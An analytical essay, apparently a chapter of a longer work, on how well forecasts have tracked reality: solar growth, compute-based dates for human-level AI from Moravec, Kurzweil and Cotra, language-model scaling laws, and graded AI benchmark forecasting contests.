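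Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that China has accounted for only about 0.05% of the decline in solar energy costs. Such shares depend heavily on how the decline is measured. For example, the fall in panel prices between 2013 and 2023 was about 0.03% of the total fall since 1956 in dollars, but about 14% if one counts the number of times the price halved. Measuring in dollars makes almost any recent contribution look negligible because most of the dollar decline happened in the early years, when prices were much higher.

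### Growth in pulses

Deployment also follows a less regular path than price. Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues, in *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth* (2026), studied how the two technologies spread through individual countries. In a typical country, growth is slow and erratic until solar power supplies about 1% of electricity, and then it speeds up. After that, many countries have a long period of roughly steady growth, made up of pulses often caused by changes in government policy.

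These pulses make S-curves unreliable for forecasting. A forecaster who fits one while growth is still speeding up may miss the coming slowdown and predict too much, while one who fits it just after a peak may mistake a pause for the final slowdown and predict too little. In China and Australia, for example, growth after the first peak was faster than before. An S-curve often fits well once the whole history is known, so a chart drawn afterwards can make the ceiling seem foreseeable all along.

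The IEA's 2019 article came out during such a pause. Chinese installations had fallen in 2018, and the agency warned that the world market might stagnate or decline without stronger policies. In hindsight, this was a gap between pulses of growth, but a lasting slowdown was a reasonable possibility at the time because wind installations had just fallen for two years.

Jakhmola and colleagues simulated 13,000 worlds of 150 countries each and trained a statistical model to predict a technology's worldwide growth from incomplete national records. In a hindcast with data up to 2015, the model's middle estimate for solar power's share of the world's electricity in 2023 was 4.8%, close to the actual share. Its estimate for onshore wind was 7.8%, compared with an actual 7%. The model did better than simple exponential curves and S-curves. However, the researchers tried several versions and kept the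 one that performed best for each technology, so the hindcasts probably make the model look more accurate than it will be on new data.

Their middle projection is that solar power will supply 12.3% of the world's electricity in 2030 and 21% in 2050, with a 50% chance that the 2050 share will be between 15% and 29%. In 2017, Creutzig and his colleagues, who had set out to correct earlier underestimates, projected 30% to 50% for 2050.

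## Dates for human-level AI drawn from computing trends

Several well-known forecasts of human-level AI extrapolate a trend in the price of computing. The forecaster estimates how much computation a human brain performs, then uses the trend to predict the year when a fixed sum of money will buy that much.

Extrapolating computing prices gives a date when people will be able to afford as much computation as a brain performs. To turn that into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster must also assume that people will soon know how to make that computation intelligent. The solar forecasts didn't need a further assumption of this kind, because they extrapolated panel prices to predict panel prices.

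### A worked example

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, based his brain estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point, so matching the retina takes

100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second,

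or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

In 1990, by Moravec's figures, $1,000 bought a computer that managed 1 MIPS. If d is the doubling time in years and B is the brain estimate in MIPS, a $1,000 computer matches the brain in the year

1990 + d × log₂(B).

For 100 million MIPS, log₂(B) is 26.6, the number of doublings needed to get there from 1 MIPS. Moravec reported that computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. The table applies each rate to three estimates of the brain's computing power.

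| Doubling time | Brain = 10 million MIPS | Brain = 100 million MIPS | Brain = 1 billion MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2013 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 18 months | 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2043 | 2050 |

A tenfold change in the brain estimate adds or removes 3.3 doublings, which shifts the date by only five years at the middle rate. People who make this argument therefore tend not to worry much about the neuroscience. The choice of doubling time matters far more, since it moves the middle column by 26 years. Neither calculation tests the assumption that intelligence will follow from computing power.

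### Moravec's changing dates

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. He looked back on them in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004), and the table is based on his account.

| Date of forecast | Brain estimate, operations per second | Machine | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, paid for by a project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
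| End of the 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, given the effort that weapons laboratories receive | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 personal computer | By about 2030 |

Moravec's 1978 *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* complicates the second row. In it, he wrote that computers could close the gap with the brain in ten years and that human equivalence might come "perhaps by the next decade". He may have changed his mind soon afterwards, or later remembered the forecast as less wrong than it was.

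The forecast date also depends on the type of machine. Moravec's own account of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, gives a date only for a $10,000 computer. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says the book forecast strong AI in about 2010, when supercomputers would reach 10 trillion operations a second. Anyone who wants to call the book right or wrong can choose between these dates.

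Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec multiplied his estimate of the brain's computing power by ten and divided the price of the machine by ten. Together, these changes required a hundred times as much computation per dollar, which takes another ten years if computation per dollar doubles every 18 months. Yet his date for human-level AI hardly moved, because computing had become cheaper faster than he had expected.

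His hardware forecasts have been fairly accurate. Supercomputers passed 10 trillion operations a second in the early 2000s, several years before his forecast date of 2010. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched in 2025 at $999, performs about 56 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, and more than 100 trillion at the lower precision that AI programs often use. The comparison is inexact, because a card is only part of a computer and an arithmetic operation is not quite an instruction, but the 1998 forecast looks right to within a few years.

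The assumption that intelligence would follow from enough computing power did badly in its one clear test. By 2010, supercomputers had been powerful enough for years according to the 1988 estimate, but nobody had built strong AI.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against the 1997 chess match in which IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was worth about 3 million MIPS when playing chess, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was only a thirtieth efficient at chess, and concluded that the match supported his figure. He had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the computing power, an efficiency of one part in 300 would have sounded just as plausible, and the match would still have seemed to confirm his estimate.

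He was also wrong about how much people would spend on AI. He expected nobody to devote a $20 million supercomputer to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He thought AI research would therefore have to wait for cheap machines, as it had between 1960 and 1990, when AI programs typically ran on about 1 MIPS even though computers became 100,000 times as powerful. In the 2020s, companies have instead built enormous data centres to train AI.

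In the same article, though, Moravec described having robots' programs learn on a supercomputer perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the robots themselves, then copying the finished program into each robot. AI companies now work in much this way, but Moravec did not use the idea when he calculated his date.

### Kurzweil and the curve from 1900

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the argument famous. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a personal computer to reach that speed in about 2020, assuming that computing power for a given price would double every year. Yudkowsky quotes a 2001 version of the argument in which $1,000 buys that much computing power in 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ and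 again expected cheap machines to reach it in about 2020. In both books he predicted human-level AI in 2029, allowing several years to develop the software.

Supercomputers reached 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2011, close to the date he forecast. His price forecast failed, as the RTX 5080 is about 350 times too slow to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second in ordinary arithmetic, and about ten times too slow even at the lowest precision it supports. If price-performance doubles every two and a half years, closing the 350-fold gap will take another 21 years.

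Kurzweil based his trend on a chart of calculations per second per $1,000 that goes back to 1900. In his post on The Technium, Kevin Kelly notes that the curve spans five kinds of hardware: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kelly counts this as further evidence that the trend was inevitable.

Kurzweil's chart plots 49 famous machines rather than a random sample. They include equipment from the 1890 American census, a relay machine from wartime codebreaking and the computer CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election victory in 1952. Machines often become famous because they were the best of their day, so a chart of famous machines leaves out the slow and overpriced ones. Some of the 49 were never on sale, so someone had to estimate their cost.

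The continuity between kinds of hardware also results partly from which hardware gets plotted. Buyers adopt a new kind once it is about as good for the money as the old one, so its first points on the chart lie near the last points of its predecessor. Kinds that never caught up are missing from the chart. The result is an envelope curve like the one Stine drew for vehicles. A smooth join between two technologies is therefore weak evidence that a third will arrive in time to continue the trend.

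The choice of machines cannot have created the growth itself. According to Moravec, who drew a similar chart, computation per dollar rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, a billionfold in all. If a historian could choose, at each end of that period, between machines that differed a hundredfold in computation per dollar, the total growth could be anywhere from ten-millionfold to a hundred-billionfold, and the doubling time anywhere from 3.4 to 2.2 years. Progress would be rapid at either rate, but the difference is large enough to move a date for human-level AI by decades.

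The points in Moravec's figures also bend upward from a straight line. The doubling time was four years before 1940 and two years afterward. A forecaster in 1940 who extended the trend since 1900 would have predicted a thousandfold improvement by 1980, a thousand times less than actually occurred. Moravec saw the bend as a hint that progress would speed up further. Instead it slowed, and by 2020 forecasters were assuming a doubling about every two and a half years.

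The points on the chart lie closer together in the 1990s. Moravec suggested this was because competition was driving poor machines off the market sooner. That is reasonable, but a chart-maker who knows the trend may also find it easier to recognise which recent machines are typical.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, published the most elaborate forecast of this kind. Moravec and Kurzweil had asked when a cheap computer could do as much computation as a brain, but Cotra asked when somebody could afford the much larger amount of computation needed to train an AI system.

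GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, illustrates the difference. Training it took about 10²³ operations, which would take about 32 years at 100 trillion operations a second, Moravec's estimate for the brain. GPT-3 was far less capable than a 32-year-old person, so 32 years of brain computation was not enough to produce human-level AI with the methods of 2020.

Cotra used several anchors, ranging from the computation in one human lifetime to all the computation done by animal brains throughout evolution. For the middle anchors, she assumed a neural network roughly as large as a brain and varied how long the system had to work at a task before finding out whether it had succeeded. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of the probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

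She then forecast three trends: how much companies would spend on a training run, how much computation a dollar would buy, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined "transformative" AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times as fast, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. This is not the same as "human-level" AI. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

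Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, and moved her median from about 2050 to 2040. One reason was that she had lowered her threshold to AI that could automate most of the work of AI research, because she expected much better systems to follow soon after. The two medians therefore describe slightly different events. She had also underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. More careful trend analysis would not have corrected this error, because it concerned prices at the time.

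Cotra acknowledged that she might revise her forecast too little, because a big revision would make her earlier judgement look bad. She also acknowledged pressure in the other direction, since most of her friends already believed that transformative AI was coming soon.

### What went wrong in the 2020 forecast

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the forecast with what followed, using a report card by John Crox. Crox graded Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which used similar inputs. The table shows yearly growth. The first figure in the middle column follows from the other two.

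| | Expected | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| The two combined ("effective computation") | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The expected rate gives 600-fold growth over five years, and the later estimate gives about 140,000-fold. Algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the gap, measured in doublings. The forecast was close on spending and hardware prices, which is impressive because it required foreseeing much of the boom in data centres.

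A simplified calculation shows why this mattered so much more than the anchors. Astral Codex Ten describes the distance from GPT-3 to human-level AI in the model as about twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold growth a year, crossing it takes

12 / log₁₀(3.6) = 21.6 years,

which leads to about 2042. At 10.7-fold growth it takes 11.7 years and leads to about 2032. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042, partly because she did not expect spending to keep growing so fast.) Making the anchor ten times larger adds less than two years at the slower rate and one year at the faster.

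Cotra had said that she spent the least time on algorithms. Her main source was a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than general ability. If she had kept the 16-month figure, her assumed rate of improvement would have been 68% a year instead of 30%, still far below the 200% that Epoch AI later estimated. Later research found that progress is faster on hard tasks, where more room for improvement remains.

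Some people had questioned this input before the report card. A pseudonymous critic, Nostalgebraist, remarked on how thin the evidence for it was. A reader's comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* in 2022 mentioned newer data suggesting that efficiency doubled every year. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also expected faster progress and thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. It is fair to say that people could have known the input was doubtful, but none of these warnings shows that they could have known it was 200%.

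When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030 as the date for human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten treats this as support for the method, because 2030 matches current opinion. But current opinion is another forecast, and many people who hold it have watched the same growth in computation. Almost any failed model also improves when someone reruns it knowing which input was wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a reader suggests that social pressure may have pushed the original date later, but admits that this is hard to test.

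### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky, who had been writing about Moore's Law and strong AI since the 1990s, thought the method itself was at fault. His 2021 essay takes the form of invented conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He argues that the date of AGI (artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI) depends on three things:

- how much computing power is available
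- how much people know about building intelligence
- how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge.

Forecasters can graph the first of these, can hardly measure the second, and know almost nothing about the third. The brain is one example of an intelligence, and evolution built it by methods quite unlike those of engineers.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips obviously use energy differently. He argues that they also use computation differently, and that comparing their computation seems more reasonable only because people know less about how they compute.

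He adds that knowledge accumulates, so an estimate that assumes today's methods will tend to give too late a date. Researchers look for methods that need less computing power and will probably find one before 2050. He also tested Cotra's figure for algorithmic progress against history. It seemed to imply that researchers with the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, with only 8 to 16 times as much computing power. He found that absurd, and the figure later turned out to be the worst of the inputs.

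Yudkowsky also argues in the essay that by 2040 somebody will look back and claim that everything since 2020 happened on trend, but that nobody can tell in advance which trend they will pick.

Cotra's defenders replied that her anchors were meant to put an upper bound on the date, not to pinpoint it. If people can one day afford even the least efficient known method of producing intelligence, they will probably have human-level AI by then, whatever method they use. That argument seems right, and the point about 20 watts doesn't undermine it. But an upper bound doesn't give a median date, and if better methods are likely to turn up first, the most probable date is earlier, as Yudkowsky said.

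The energy comparison is also less damaging than it seems, because more computation has often made AI programs more capable, whereas more electricity does not by itself improve a computer. Moravec listed examples from robot vision, in which 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to track a complicated patch of grey and 100 MIPS to follow a road. These examples don't show how much computation human-level AI needs, but they are a reason to track computation more closely than electricity use.

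Events since 2021 have favoured the defenders on this point. According to Astral Codex Ten, more computation has driven most of the improvement in AI, and no change in methods has been large enough to make Cotra's framework useless. Yudkowsky's expectation of a date before 2050 looks better than Cotra's median. But he expected this mainly because he thought researchers would find a new approach, and so far the old one has produced results sooner than Cotra expected.

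Another part of his case now looks weak. He cited a rule, credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's 2020 median of 2050 fitted it exactly. But Moravec predicted in the 1970s that it was ten or twenty years away, and Cotra's 2022 median was eighteen years away.

### Right dates and wrong reasons

Three forecasts from the late 1990s could still prove correct. Kurzweil's date for human-level AI was 2029, and Moravec's was about 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century. If human-level AI arrives in about 2030, admirers will be able to point to all three as successes, but they will not be independent, because all three writers compared estimates of the brain's computing power with the same trend in computing.

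How the AI arrived would also matter. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy a brain's worth of computation before 2029. If human-level AI arrives in 2029 from data centres that cost billions, while $1,000 still buys far less computation than he predicted, two of his errors will have cancelled out. He would deserve credit for taking the possibility seriously and for expecting computation to matter, but his success would be no reason to trust the next date he derives from the price of a personal computer.

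Cotra's date may well be twenty years too late, but she identified the quantities that mattered and got several nearly right. Forecasters looking for a method to reuse can learn more from her report than from Kurzweil's work, because it shows which part of the method failed. Kurzweil's date would still have been the better one to act on.

With enough forecasts, one will be close. If ten people choose dates evenly spread over fifty years, one of them will be within two and a half years of the truth whenever the event falls in that period. Afterwards people will quote that forecaster and forget the rest. Moravec alone gave dates from the mid-1980s to 2030. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted the means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years", which has not happened. He also said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and that range could still prove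 right. Yudkowsky mentions his own failed estimate, made in 1999, that a self-improving AI would probably surpass humanity in 2020.

Later readers tend to leave such misses out. Another comment under Cotra's 2022 update says that Moravec and Kurzweil's view that AI progress would speed up without a sudden break "has aged much better" than Yudkowsky's view. That is a fair judgement of their general view, but the comment does not mention Moravec's 1978 forecast.

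In 2026, Astral Codex Ten still places human-level AI in the future. It describes the current debate as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates mostly from people who expect today's methods to fail. Those people may be right, so the real uncertainty is wider than that range. Even forecasters who work together disagree. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding as 2029 and Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s.

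The forecasts with the earliest dates will soon be testable. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6%. This estimate required a more exact definition of "powerful AI" so that the prediction could be proven false.

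## Language-model scaling laws and the forecasts recorded since 2021

Most of the predicted dates for human-level AI have not arrived, so nobody can check them yet. Since 2020, researchers have also published narrower forecasts that people could check within a few years. Some concern how well a language model predicts text, which has followed a trend line closely. Others concern what AI systems can do, such as solving competition math problems, which forecasters have found much harder to predict.

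### The scaling law of 2020

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its prediction error, usually called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be 2.3 if the model always gave the correct token a probability of 10%, and 1.6 if it always gave it 20%.

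Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss falls as models grow. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They then fitted the formula

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076,

where L is the loss and N is the number of parameters. The formula applies when developers have plenty of text and train the model until it stops improving. For 1.5 billion parameters it gives

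(8.8 × 10¹³ / 1.5 × 10⁹)^0.076 = 58,667^0.076 = 2.30.

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced a few months later, had 175 billion parameters. For a model of that size the formula gives 503^0.076, or 1.60. A model 117 times as large as any that Kaplan and colleagues had tested should therefore give the correct token about twice the probability, 20% instead of 10%. (GPT-3 itself did not have unlimited text, so its real loss need not match.)

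A relation like this is a power law, and it makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and the amount of computation. Under the law for computation, using ten times as much computation lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much. Unlike the usual chart of Moore's Law, a chart of a scaling law does not have time on its horizontal axis, so to get a date from it, a forecaster must also predict when somebody will pay for a model of a given size.

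The straight lines could not continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that two of their laws would eventually contradict each other, because the law for computation would predict a lower loss than the law for data allowed. They estimated that this would happen at about a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and 10,000 petaflop-days of computation (a petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), though each figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They expected the laws to fail at or before that point, and conjectured that language models of this type might reach their maximum performance there.

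They thought this point was still many orders of magnitude away. By early 2022, DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with 5.76 × 10²³ operations, or about 6,700 petaflop-days. Later models used far more computation and kept improving, so the conjecture about a maximum was too cautious.

### A different balance of size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of tokens it is trained on. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most of any increase in computation should go into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. The table shows what each recommended for a hundredfold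 increase in computation.

| Recommendation | Growth in model size | Growth in training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models. In one of their three methods, they chose nine amounts of computation and trained models of various sizes with each, giving the smaller models more text. For each amount, the graph of loss against model size was U-shaped, like Moore's graph of cost against the number of components, and its lowest point marked the best size. They then fitted a line to show how the best size grows with computation. In all three methods, as computation increased, the best model size and the amount of text grew at nearly equal rates.

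DeepMind made a prediction that could have failed. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It calculated that a model a quarter of the size, trained on about four times as much text, would perform better for the same computation. It built this model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

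Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers normally lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and measured the loss partway through, when the rate was still high. A shorter run with its own schedule would have done better, so they misjudged how much additional text helped. Most of their models were also very small, and the relationship between computation and the best model size curves slightly at larger scales.

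Before 2022 much of the industry followed the earlier recommendation. GPT-3, Gopher and two other large models ranged from 175 to 530 billion parameters, yet their developers trained all four on 270 to 300 billion tokens. Developers had come to use the scaling law as a plan, much as chip makers had used Moore's Law. Following it gave them better models, but a different plan would have produced even better ones for the same money.

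The newer recommendation has also been corrected. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed the data behind it and challenged the margins of error that Hoffmann and colleagues had reported. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains why developers now deliberately exceed the rule of thumb they took from that work, about 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model trained for longer costs more to train but less to run, which matters when millions of people use it.

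### From prediction error to ability

A forecast of a model's loss is not enough to predict what the model can do. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps, each of which must be right. A model that gets 90% of steps right solves the problem 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99%, 82% of the time. The same progress looks modest on a plot of correct steps but like a leap on a plot of solved problems. To predict the leap, a forecaster would need to know how many steps the problems take and how often the model will get a step right, which cannot be determined from the loss on ordinary text.

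Kaplan and colleagues raised this difficulty themselves, writing that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability" and that researchers still had to find out whether a lower loss led to better results on useful tasks. They compared the loss to the growth of the whole economy, which does not show which technologies are behind it.

Loss is still a useful measure because researchers can track it over a huge range of model sizes, whereas a benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%. *AI #197*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its models over time and suggested it as a measure of progress. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.3 is a perplexity of about 10, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

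### Whether scaling was obviously going to work

Evidence from before GPT-3 pointed towards the success of large language models, and in hindsight that success can seem easy to have foreseen. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that in 2017 Hestness and colleagues found predictable improvement with scale across several kinds of task. In 2019 the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that exploit more computation had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. But in 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus had argued that deep learning, the technique behind these models, would need to be supplemented by other techniques to reach human-level intelligence.

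In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results strongly suggested that "larger models will continue to perform better". But in a list of caveats, they said they had no solid theory for any of the laws, so "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". Five years later, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* still described the reason for the power law as unclear.

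Saying that scaling would "work" can mean that the loss would keep falling or that the models would become highly capable. By early 2020 there was good evidence that the loss would keep falling for a while, though even the researchers who had measured this trend conjectured a limit to it that developers soon passed. It was much less obvious that the models would become highly capable. In 2021, when GPT-3 and the scaling laws were both public, professional forecasters put probabilities on what AI would be able to do within a year, and their estimates were far too low.

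### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned those forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) describes the contest, in which forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests on which the best score was then 6.9%.

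| Question, for 30 June 2022 | Forecast in 2021 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher than forecast |
| Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower than forecast |

The forecasters had considered the actual MATH and MMLU scores very unlikely, placing them in the far tails of their distributions. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had been surprised that they expected even that much progress. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

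Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which could explain part of the failure but does not explain all of it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group chosen for its good record, to forecast MATH scores for 2026 using software without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, who forecast separately, thought his own distribution would very probably have missed the result even without the limit.

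The size of the forecasting error depended on a coincidence. Google published its 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If it had published a day later, the best score would still have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have seemed slightly too optimistic, even though the forecasters understood what AI could do just as poorly.

A reader commenting on Steinhardt's article suggested that forecasters could have done better by looking at how quickly scores usually rise on new benchmarks and allowing for a wider range. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The commenter thought forecasters should have given even a score of 80% on MATH more than a 5% chance, but acknowledged not having made such a prediction beforehand.

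Forecasts improved in the second year. In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was 86.4%, at the 66th. The crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result by a wide margin. These forecasts were easier than those of 2021 because everybody could already know about the previous year's jump.

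### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test. According to its summary of *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October 2022. Some were experts in subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to what later happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

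| Result, by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about 1 in 500. But the results are not independent, because better language models make all four more likely. The table is therefore evidence of one large mistake about the pace of AI rather than four separate ones.

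In the same tournament, both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. A person who read only the AI results could easily conclude, wrongly, that the forecasters underestimated new technology in general.

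Individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the existing trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

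In 2025, the institute announced that it would survey the same panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy roughly every month. In spring 2026, the panel's median estimate was an 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence existed. Assuming they did, the median estimate of the year was 2050. No one can grade that forecast for a long time, but the institute has already said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

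### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters overestimated progress. *2025 in AI predictions* collects and grades earlier statements about that year. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which the collection rates as mostly false. Aidan McLaughlin had given a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, but none did. The programmer Victor Taelin had offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year his company would build an AI as good as he was at proving theorems, but it did not.

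Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey that asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025. Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. They forecast a best score of 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. But they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

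The most detailed recent forecast is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. In February 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025.

| Prediction in AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
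| Leading company's annualized revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025 | $500 billion as of October 2025 |

The authors estimated how fast actual progress was compared with the scenario. They had expected SWE-bench scores to rise from 72% to 85%, but the actual rise was 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted increase. Averaged over categories, progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 21 months after publication, at the start of 2027, would take about 32 months and happen at the end of that year. The authors also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so they put the equivalent date at mid-2028.

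That 65% depends on several choices. A plain average over the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* uses 65% instead. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which of two curves the authors used. The 0.66 figure comes from the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

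The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low, at 17%. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, this was mostly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. They had revised that starting level more than the rate of growth. They have since put the overall pace at about 75% of what they forecast. At that rate, the event forecast to be 21 months away would take 28 months to arrive, four months less than at 65%.

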